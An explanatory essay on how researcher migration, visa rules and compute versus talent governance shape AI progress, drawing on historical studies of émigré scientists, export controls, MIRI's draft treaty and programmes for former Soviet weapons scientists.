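When a researcher moves to another country, the move can affect which country leads much more than it affects world progress. Suppose a researcher would produce 10 useful results a year at home and 15 in the United States, where there are more chips. The world gains 5 results a year, but the gap between the two countries changes by 25, because one loses 10 and the other gains 15. Suppose the newcomer also takes a job from an American, whose output falls from 12 to 8. The world's gain shrinks to 1 result a year, while the gap still changes by 21.

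Three studies of historical shocks measured such effects, and they reached different conclusions about how much a country gains from foreign scientists.

### German chemists in the United States

The Nazi dismissals that damaged German universities also sent scientists abroad. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013) found in *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* that 93 of the 535 academic chemists in Germany and Austria lost their posts, and 26 of those later worked in the United States. The team used the US patent office's classes of inventions as research fields. They compared the 60 classes in which the émigrés had patents with 106 in which only other German chemists did.

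The table shows how many patents American inventors received per class each year, excluding the émigrés' own:

| | Before the émigrés arrived | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Émigrés' fields | 149.3 | 287.3 |
| Comparison fields | 218.4 | 248.6 |

Patents rose by 138.0 in the émigrés' fields and by 30.2 in the comparison fields, a difference of about 108. After accounting for things like the age of each field and how much foreigners patented in it, the difference was 75.4, or 31% of the comparison fields' average.

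Because the émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to grow anyway, the team made a second estimate based on the fields in which dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when none of them could have been planning for an American career. This gave an increase of 71%. The first estimate may be too low partly because anti-Semitism kept émigrés out of some of the most promising work. The chemical company Du Pont, for example, rejected the eminent biochemist Carl Neuberg for looking too Jewish.

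Inventors who were new to the émigrés' fields produced the gains, while those already working there became no more productive. Most of the new inventors had never patented in any of the 166 classes, so they weren't moving from one branch of chemistry to another.

But an extra 75.4 patents in each of 60 classes is about 4,500 a year, or 174 per émigré professor. Some patents count in more than one class, but 26 people still can't plausibly explain a rise that large. They were part of a much larger movement of refugees, and Moser and colleagues found that younger German chemists who had not yet become professors patented in the same fields. The study is therefore better evidence for the value of a wave of skilled refugees than for that of 26 stars.

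### The American quotas of the 1920s

In 1921 and 1924 the United States introduced quotas that sharply cut immigration from eastern and southern Europe. *Immigration and Innovation* (Moser, Parsa and San, 2025) uses the biographies of more than 82,000 American scientists to estimate that American science lost 1,164 people over three decades as a result. That is about 38 a year, equivalent to losing a major physics department every year.

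The quotas exempted professors and students, yet about 670 of the missing scientists would have come as students. The law apparently discouraged even people it still allowed in, because it declared whole nationalities unwelcome.

The team then compared fields where eastern and southern Europeans had been prominent before the quotas with fields where they had not. After 1924, American scientists patented 30% less in the first group relative to the second. Canada had no such quotas, and its scientists' patenting in those fields did not fall, which suggests that the fields were not simply in decline. The estimate depends on the method, however. An earlier version of the study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Scientific Cost of Immigrant Quotas* (2021), reported a 68% fall.

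The missing immigrants would have produced only about 6% of the lost patents themselves. Scientists born in the United States would have produced the rest, but did not because fewer of them worked in the affected fields and those who did patented less. Some had probably lost potential collaborators. The mathematician Paul Erdős, for example, found 60% of his new co-authors in the United States before it refused to readmit him in 1954, compared with 24% while he was shut out.

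Scientists were a tiny share of the people the quotas kept out. Davison, Doran and Yoon (2025) found that the loss of mass immigration cut patenting by 11% among affected inventors, apparently because firms that depended on large workforces invented less when they had fewer workers. If the affected scientific fields were the ones that relied on such firms, some of the 30% may be due to the loss of factory workers rather than scientists.

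### Soviet mathematicians

When the Soviet Union collapsed, 1,051 of its mathematicians emigrated, 336 of them to the United States. Between 1992 and 2008, the average émigré in the United States published 20 more papers than the average American mathematician. The émigrés also brought ideas that few Americans knew. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked every American who might know the answer before a Soviet visitor helped him.

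Soviet and American mathematicians had worked largely in isolation from each other, and had specialised in different subjects. The Soviets published 1.4 papers for every American paper on integral equations, for example, but only 0.06 for every American paper in statistics. Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, could therefore compare Americans in subjects where the Soviets were strong with Americans in subjects where they were not. They predicted what each group would have published from 1992 to 1999 if members' careers had followed the earlier pattern:

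| Group | Predicted papers a year | Actual papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Americans whose work overlapped most with the Soviets' (top quarter) | 5,062 | 4,015 |
| Americans in the middle half | 3,519 | 3,607 |
| Americans whose work overlapped least (bottom quarter) | 901 | 1,253 |
| Soviet émigrés | – | 371 |
| Total | 9,482 | 9,245 |

The Americans who had the most to learn from the émigrés published 21% less than predicted. Many moved to lower-ranked universities or stopped publishing. The émigrés' papers roughly made up for the loss, so total American output hardly changed.

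The émigrés' doctoral students later published more than other students but made up only about 3% of the total. Students whose American advisers worked in Soviet-style subjects did worse, and there were enough of them to outweigh the gain.

### Why the results differ

The number of good jobs in mathematics barely grew. American departments that awarded doctorates employed 6,008 full-time mathematicians with doctorates in the 1990–91 academic year and 6,147 four years later, and the number at the top-ranked departments fell. A department with a fixed number of posts has one fewer for Americans if it hires a Russian. Journals also had limited space. The number of patents has no similar limit, and a chemical company that expects to profit from a new line of research can hire more people to pursue it.

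Evidence from other countries supports this explanation. Borjas and Doran found that competing mathematicians lost most in countries that received many émigrés, and in those where mathematicians published in the same journals as the rest of the world. Both jobs and journal space seem to have mattered.

The chemistry and mathematics studies disagree less than their main results suggest, because neither found that existing researchers in the newcomers' fields became more productive. The chemistry gains came from people who entered those fields, and most took decades to appear, peaking in the 1950s and early 1960s. The émigré chemists also entered fields where Americans patented relatively little, so they had fewer people to displace. The quota study is harder to reconcile with the others, because it found that scientists already working in the affected fields patented less when immigrants stopped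 coming.

Chips at a frontier lab may be limited in the way university posts were in mathematics, since a newcomer's experiments can displace someone else's. But labs have been adding chips and staff quickly, which makes them more like the growing chemical industry. A researcher who moves from a country with few chips to one with many is therefore likely to speed up the field as a whole. Anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast would see that as a drawback.

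### Where AI researchers come from

The most widely used figures on AI talent come from *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, published by the think tank MacroPolo. It looked at the authors of papers accepted by NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, in 2019 and 2022. MacroPolo treated these authors as roughly the top 20% of AI researchers, and recorded where they took their first degree and where they worked:

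| | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | 47% |
| First degree from the United States | 20% | 18% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% |

Researchers with undergraduate degrees from China made up 38% of those working at American institutions in 2022, slightly more than those with American undergraduate degrees. Using payroll data, Akcigit and colleagues found that Chinese and Indian researchers account for nearly all of the growth in the foreign-born share of the industry workforce. The most famous hires are often immigrants too. When Meta announced its superintelligence group in 2025, it named 11 new recruits, all immigrants, seven of them born in China.

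Few leading Chinese researchers in the United States seem to have returned to China. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace followed 100 who were at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still in the United States in 2025, while ten had moved to China. China's growing share of AI researchers therefore probably comes mainly from younger people who never left.

But some who return are prominent. Yonghui Wu left Google for ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, in 2025, and Shunyu Yao left OpenAI and became chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent. If stars matter most, these two moves could matter more than the 87 people who stayed.

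The United States' lead also depends on whom we count. Of the top 2% of researchers in 2022, 57% worked in the United States and 12% in China, a much larger gap than in the top 20%. But these figures are four years old, and they cover only people who publish.

### DeepSeek's researchers

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, a 2025 study by Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, traced the careers of about 200 researchers who wrote five DeepSeek papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China. About a quarter had spent time at an American institution, but most of those had since returned to China.

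DeepSeek therefore built a model close to the frontier with a team trained mostly at home. If the United States had admitted no Chinese students, most of the authors would have had the same education. That policy would have affected the quarter with American experience, but we don't know how much they learned there. We also don't know how important they were to the company, because an author list doesn't show who made the crucial decisions.

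Recruiting DeepSeek's researchers might slow the company more than refusing to train them. If all 200 contribute equally, DeepSeek would lose 5% of its research when ten are hired away. If ten people do half the research, a rival that hired five of them would reduce it by 25%. Even then, DeepSeek would keep its code and chips, and it could replace those who left with some of China's many other strong graduates.

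The Chinese government seems to worry about losing such people. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets or that American authorities would detain them. The Information, a technology news site, reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. These measures could prevent leaks but also make Chinese labs less attractive to researchers who want to attend conferences or work abroad later.

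### Visa rules in 2026

American companies hire most skilled foreign workers on H-1B visas, which the government allocates by lottery because applicants far outnumber the 85,000 places available each year. In September 2025 President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for each new H-1B worker they brought from abroad (Clark Hill, *First Circuit Reinstates District Court’s Order Vacating $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee*, 2026).

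Courts have disagreed about whether the $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas is legal. A federal judge in Washington upheld it in December 2025 (Jackson Lewis, *$100K H-1B Fee Case Fast-Tracked in Federal Appeals Court*). In June 2026 another judge struck it down in a case brought by 20 states (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* (2026)), and in July an appeals court refused to let the government collect it while the case continued. Trump renewed the fee in September even though it was blocked, and added further restrictions on hiring skilled foreigners (Anderson (2026), *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*).

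The administration is also trying to charge employers through ordinary regulation. In August, the Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposed a fee of $103,265 for every H-1B application that counts towards the annual limit, including those for people with advanced degrees from American universities. This fee would matter much more for AI than the original one, which did not apply to foreign students already in the country who switched to a work visa. Many foreign researchers at American labs began as doctoral students in the United States.

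The proposed fee is about 1% of a year's pay for a researcher hired by a lab at $10 million, but more than two-thirds for a new graduate hired by a startup at $150,000. The H-1B visa lottery has also favoured better-paid workers since February 2026, according to Particle.news' *Appeals Court Speeds Challenge to $100,000 H‑1B Fee* (2026). Both changes make it harder to hire from the broader pool of researchers but barely affect the hiring of stars.

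Stars can also enter the United States on the O-1 visa for people of extraordinary ability, which has no annual limit and no lottery. Applicants can qualify with evidence such as major prizes, influential papers or unusually high pay. A similar green card lets such people settle permanently without an employer's sponsorship. A promising student with one good paper would struggle to qualify for either.

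Other governments have tried to take advantage of American restrictions:

- **European Union:** In May 2025 it announced €500 million over three years to attract researchers from abroad, in all fields of science.
- **Britain:** It set up a £54 million fund to bring in researchers and their teams over five years. Its Global Talent visa lets leading researchers come without a job offer.
- **China:** In October 2025 it introduced the K visa, which lets young science and technology graduates come without an employer to sponsor them.

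The European and British schemes are too small to compete for stars. Britain's whole fund is worth about a quarter of the largest package Meta offered a single recruit. The schemes may work better for academics and junior researchers, who cost less and may value stability more than pay.

Companies can also hire people in countries that will admit them. The economist Britta Glennon found that multinational companies created about four jobs abroad for every ten H-1B workers they could not bring to the United States. Frontier labs already have offices in cities like London and Zurich, so under a stricter visa policy the United States may lose a researcher whom an American lab still employs. The researcher's neighbours and students, and any startup the researcher later founds, would then be abroad too.

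### Openness and restriction

The main argument for open immigration is that a country gains researchers and its rivals lose them. Its strength depends partly on whether a government can identify the most important researchers in advance. If a few established stars determine progress, the United States could charge everyone else high visa fees and lose little, as long as the stars could still get O-1 visas. But the stars of 2036 may be students today, and luck affects which of them get their first job at a top firm. A country that admits only proven talent will miss people who would have become exceptional after they arrived.

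The quotas of the 1920s also show the risk of relying on exemptions. American law still admitted students, but many stopped coming. A Chinese researcher who qualifies for an O-1 visa today might likewise choose Toronto or Beijing if friends and former classmates can't get visas, or if the rules seem likely to change again.

People who favour restriction worry most about espionage. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and former Google engineer, of stealing AI secrets. He had copied more than 1,000 confidential files, many about the systems Google uses to train its models, while working with technology companies in China. The Chinese government can also pressure researchers through relatives in China, so even someone with no wish to spy might give in.

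However, nationality is a crude way to identify spies. Klaus Fuchs, who gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb, was a German refugee. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work on the same project, was also a German refugee. A ban on German refugees would have kept Fuchs off the project, but it would also have excluded Bethe. It would not have stopped Theodore Hall, a physicist born in New York who also passed secrets to the Soviets.

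Restrictions can also send talent directly to a rival. Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, lost his security clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties. The United States prevented him from leaving for five years and then let him go to China, where he led the missile programme. The programme also had Soviet help at first, so he was not the only reason it succeeded, but the United States gained no comparable expert in return.

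The espionage argument also depends on how many people hold the important knowledge. If only 50 people at a lab know its most valuable methods, the lab can vet and monitor them closely, whatever their nationality, and still hire widely for other jobs. If thousands of people each know something useful, close vetting becomes expensive and a ban based on nationality looks simpler, but the lab also depends on those thousands for its progress. More than a third of leading researchers at American institutions have first degrees from Chinese universities, and excluding them all would do far more damage than losing a few secrets that rivals might learn within months anyway.

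Restricting immigration makes more sense to someone who wants to slow AI down everywhere. Keeping researchers in countries with fewer chips could reduce what they achieve, at least until those countries buy more chips. It would also leave more of them working for governments and companies that American regulators have no authority over.

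## Governing compute or governing talent

Visa and non-compete rules affect where researchers work, but governments seldom write them with AI in mind. A government that wants to steer AI directly can track, limit or allocate chips and training compute (compute-based governance), or use rules and incentives to influence researchers (talent-based governance).

### Four tests

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, make a detailed case for governing compute. They argue that chips have four properties that make them easier to control than data or algorithms, which people can easily copy. The table applies the same tests to researchers:

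| Test | AI chips | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Can a government detect them? | Frontier training takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity | Papers and job profiles identify many of them, but one person can work unnoticed |
| Can it exclude people from using them? | A seller can refuse to ship a chip | A court can bar someone from a job but can't remove what they know |
| Can it measure them? | Engineers can count calculations | Nobody has a reliable measure of research ability |
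| Do they come from a few suppliers? | A handful of companies dominate the key steps | A few labs employ the best-known ones, but universities worldwide train more every year |

Chips pass all four tests, at least in large numbers. Their supply chain is especially narrow. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) note in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine essential to producing them. They think that anyone would struggle to hide 100,000 top-end chips and that intelligence agencies could probably find 10,000. Finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

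Whether a government could keep track of researchers depends on how many of them matter. Scher and colleagues estimate that top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. They also cite David Luan, then the head of an Amazon AI lab, who said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge compute budget to develop a frontier model. A government could track that few people if progress depends on them, but if other researchers can replace them, it would have to track thousands, plus the students about to enter the field.

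Compute limits can also miss important discoveries. Sastry and colleagues point out that the inventors of the transformer used about as much data and compute as earlier researchers already had.

### Export controls, thresholds and reporting

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and has tightened and loosened the limits several times. In January 2026 it agreed to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chip case by case. Smugglers get around the limits. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced they had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. At the price Scher and colleagues give, about $31,000 each, $160 million would buy roughly 5,000 chips. By their estimate of the chips' speed, 5,000 could perform 10²⁵ calculations in under a month. DeepSeek is thought to have used less than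 half that many calculations to train R1.

A company can also rent chips it can't legally buy, by using a foreign data centre over the internet. Renting is easier to stop than smuggling, because the data centre's owner can cut off a customer at any time, but the owner may have no duty to find out who the customer really is.

By December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind the best public closed models, so export controls have not kept Chinese labs far behind. The controls may still have widened the gap, since nobody knows how good those models would be if Chinese labs could buy all the chips they wanted.

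Some laws use training compute to decide which developers they cover. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and California's SB 53 applies to developers who exceed 10²⁶. R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴, falls below both thresholds. A fixed threshold also exempts better models every year. If methods become three times as efficient annually, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations today would take about 4 × 10²⁴ three years later. Legislators can lower the threshold, but that burdens more small developers.

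Reporting rules have a different weakness, since regulators depend on developers to calculate their own training compute honestly. Sastry and colleagues discuss requiring cloud companies to report large training runs as well, which would help regulators check developers' figures. They also discuss an international register of chips. Such records could expose private data and trade secrets, and whoever controls the chips could gain too much power, so Sastry and colleagues recommend not regulating small amounts of compute.

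That exemption leaves room for research. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites a study of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these methods with the equivalent of fewer than eight Nvidia H100 chips. Scher knows of no reliable way to find every group of chips that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so someone with eight chips might invent a method without learning whether it would improve a frontier model.

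### Rules and incentives for researchers

Whistleblower protection lets employees report danger without losing their jobs or breaking a contract. SB 53 protects staff at frontier developers who report a catastrophic risk, but only if their job is to assess or manage such risks. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would also cover contractors, suppliers and relatives, cancel any non-disclosure agreement that blocked a report, and offer asylum.

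Governments could also pay whistleblowers. Scher suggests copying America's financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Under current law, such rewards would be small for staff at a frontier lab. SB 53 limits fines to $1 million per violation, so a 30% share would be at most $300,000, whereas OpenAI's employees have received $1.5 million in stock on average. Staff probably care more about being able to speak freely and keep their shares.

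If AI researchers needed a professional licence, a board could bar reckless ones from the field, as medical boards can bar doctors. A researcher could then refuse a dangerous order by pointing out that they might lose their licence for obeying it. But a board needs an agreed standard of good practice, and labs still struggle to tell which tests show that a model is safe. Licensing would also achieve little if it exempted companies' own staff, as many American states' licensing laws do for engineers.

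The United States already controls some technical conversations. Under its "deemed export" rule, a company that shares controlled technology with a foreign national in the United States may need a licence, as if it were exporting the technology to that person's country. If the government applied this rule to training methods, a lab might have to split teams by nationality. Labs can also vet their staff. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include government-standard vetting and travel limits in their strictest security levels.

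A gentler option is to fund careers in AI safety. Meta's largest offer in 2025 came to $75 million a year, which would pay for 300 safety researchers at $250,000 each. Funding safety careers restricts nobody's freedom, but it doesn't stop anyone from doing dangerous research, and some of the people it trains will probably leave for better-paid work on capabilities.

### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until they can do so safely. Their draft treaty combines limits on compute with limits on research. A coalition led by the United States and China would:

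- ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and monitor those above 10²²;
- allow groups of more than 16 H100s only in monitored data centres;
- ban or monitor research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, helps people avoid monitoring, or improves AI chips.

People could keep using existing models, and research on specific uses such as medical diagnosis would remain legal.

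Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but think limits on chips would fail without it. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to train a model using 10²⁴ calculations. If training methods kept becoming three times as efficient each year, after two years of this progress the same chips could train an equally capable model in 81 days. Eventually home computers might be enough. A single discovery can also bring years of progress at once, as the transformer did when it cut the compute needed about sevenfold.

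To enforce the research limits, governments would interview people who had worked on restricted topics, keep track of where they worked, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher lists 28 measures that could help, including polygraphs and sting operations. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut effort on frontier research to 1–10% of its previous level. If progress fell in proportion, at 10% a threefold gain in efficiency would take ten years instead of one. It could come much sooner if the people who carried on were the best researchers, or if AI agents helped them.

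The draft raises serious problems for civil liberty, because governments would monitor law-abiding people because of what they know. Scher warns that officials could misuse some of these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Scher and colleagues reply that the threat to freedom would be greater without a treaty, since one to ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. That risk is a good reason to accept intrusive measures only if they would work and milder ones would not.

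It is also unclear whether the US government could legally ban the spread of ideas that private citizens develop themselves. Since 1946, the United States has treated nuclear weapons design information as secret from the moment someone thinks of it. In 1979, the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on this principle.

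Even if such a ban were legal, it would be hard to enforce, because researchers can develop ideas on paper and discuss them in private. A vague ban could also discourage legitimate work, since scientists unsure whether a topic was legal might avoid foreign co-authors and conferences, including safety conferences. Researchers may accept limits more readily when they draw them up themselves. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar, in California, agreed to avoid some especially dangerous experiments that combined DNA from different organisms.

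### Paying former Soviet weapons scientists

Governments can also pay people to use their expertise for something else. Russian state funding for science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994, and Western governments feared that unpaid weapons experts would sell their skills abroad. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* describes how the former director of a bioweapons institute, desperate for work, offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow.

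Two programmes paid such people to do civilian research. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates* dates the first, the International Science and Technology Center, to 1992. The US Department of Energy set up the second in 1994.

Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed more than 600 Russian scientists at 20 institutes to find out whether this help worked. In *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), they reported that about a fifth would consider working in a "rogue" state. The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, an account of a lecture by Ball, puts the share at 12% among scientists who had received Western grants and 25% among those who had not.

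The survey supports the programmes only weakly. Scientists who win grants may have better prospects at home anyway, and saying you would consider moving is different from doing it. The ministry in charge of nuclear weapons refused to let the team into its institutes, so the survey missed many of the most important people. The State Department programme that the survey was evaluating also paid for it. Nobody had good figures on what scientists actually did. About 300 people from the Soviet bioweapons programme emigrated, but no one knew how many went to countries of concern.

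Government auditors were more critical. The Department of Energy said it had supported more than 16,770 scientists, but GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) examined projects involving about 6,450 of them and found that over half did not claim to have weapons experience. The department also said it had helped create 2,790 long-term jobs, a number it had not checked. Staff at ten institutes said the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists, so a programme meant to find other work for former weapons experts was also helping to sustain the institutes that had employed them.

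Two members of Congress said the Department of Energy had also paid $3.4 million to two institutes that were helping Iran build a nuclear reactor, according to Physics Today's *DOE aid to Russian weapons scientists said to abet Iran*. After the audit, the department's intelligence office began checking participants' backgrounds, and the department decided to phase out more than 50 lower-priority projects (GAO).

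There is stronger evidence for a private scheme from the same period, though it had a different aim. The financier George Soros gave $500 emergency grants to more than 28,000 Soviet scientists of all kinds. Ganguli (2017), in *Saving Soviet Science*, compared scientists just above and just below the grant cut-off, who should have been very similar. The grants more than doubled recipients' publications and led more of them to stay in science.

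The comparison with AI fails because top AI researchers are rich and rivals bid for them. *Politics, bureaucracy, and the proliferation of nuclear knowledge*, published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, explains that the American programmes assumed a desperate weapons scientist was a proliferation risk. Soros's emergency grants totalled about $14 million, less than a fifth of what Meta offered one recruit for one year. Nobody could use a weapons designer's knowledge without plutonium, which gave governments another chance to stop the designer, whereas an AI researcher may need only a few chips to make a discovery.

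Paying researchers would make more sense if a treaty like MIRI's had just closed the labs. Thousands of researchers would then be out of work, and a government would only need to offer them interesting jobs with decent pay. The audit suggests that the government should first decide whose knowledge is dangerous, then count how many of those people stay in civilian work rather than how many it has paid.

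### Can researchers bargain over how labs use their work?

Researchers can also influence AI without a government's help. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, argued that AI workers could bargain with their employers because they had scarce skills and a strong shared culture. Researchers have bargaining power because a lab can't easily replace them and they can find other well-paid jobs. They can also put pressure on other institutions. In 2018, for example, 50 people signed a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, because of its links with an arms company. KAIST soon said it would not work on autonomous weapons.

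Belfield also wrote that this power could weaken if universities trained researchers faster than demand grew, if the work came to need less skill, or if a larger workforce shared fewer values. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) cites some evidence that staff have since resisted less as large AI companies have taken on more military work. Competition for top researchers has become much fiercer since 2020, so resistance should have grown if scarcity were all that mattered. Shared values probably matter at least as much, and people with valuable company stock have more to lose from a fight with their employer.

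AI agents could weaken workers further. Suppose 300 of a lab's 1,000 researchers stop work. Without agents, the lab loses 30% of its research labour. At OpenAI in August 2026, agents did 3.1 days of work for every day of human work. At that ratio, the lab loses only about 7% if the remaining staff can keep all the agents running and a day of agent work is worth a day of human work. But if the agents directed by those 300 people stop too, the lab still loses 30%.

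AI agents probably shift power from ordinary researchers to the few whose direction a lab can't replace. A protest by hundreds of engineers might achieve less than it would have in 2018, while one research leader's threat to resign might achieve more. This could make staff less likely to restrain a reckless lab, because research leaders are few and may have helped make the decision that staff would need to oppose. The leaders will lose their power too if agents also learn to choose good experiments.

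### Which approach suits which view

If a few star researchers determine AI progress, governing talent could be powerful, since a government would have to influence only a few hundred people. But it would also be risky, because harsh rules could drive some of them to a rival country.

If compute determines frontier progress, rules for researchers restrict their freedom for little benefit, because someone else will soon make the same discoveries. Limits on chips should then work much better. Mertens and colleagues, whose regression attributes most frontier progress to compute, expect that this progress may slow significantly if compute grows more slowly.

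If organisations decide where frontier AI goes, it makes more sense to regulate labs, for example by requiring audits and accident reports. Regulators can still use compute to identify which labs need regulating, as California does, and whistleblowers can tell them whether a lab follows its own rules.

Governments can regulate both compute and talent, and limits on compute may make talented people more important. Suppose a star makes every experiment twice as informative. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, if chips and labour are poor substitutes (σ = 0.5), halving a lab's compute increases the star's contribution to research effort from 33% to 50%. Labs would then have more reason to compete for people with good research taste, and countries under export controls would have more reason to recruit experts in efficient training. But if chips and labour are good substitutes (σ = 2.58), halving compute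 reduces the star's contribution from 47% to 36%. The limit slows research in both cases, because a lab with the star and half its chips does no better than one with all its chips and no star.

AI agents also make the two approaches harder to separate, because they do research and run on chips. A government that limits a lab's chips also limits how many agents the lab can run, and Scher notes that monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal objections than monitoring people. But once AI can do the research, a secret project no longer needs to recruit experts, who might reveal it. Anyone with access to a model's files can copy it, and smaller models may run on home computers, where inspectors won't see them.

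Until then, an engineer could report a secret data centre that intelligence agencies had missed. Chip inspectors who review the code for a large training run could also look for unfamiliar methods, which would suggest that somebody had done banned research on a few chips elsewhere.
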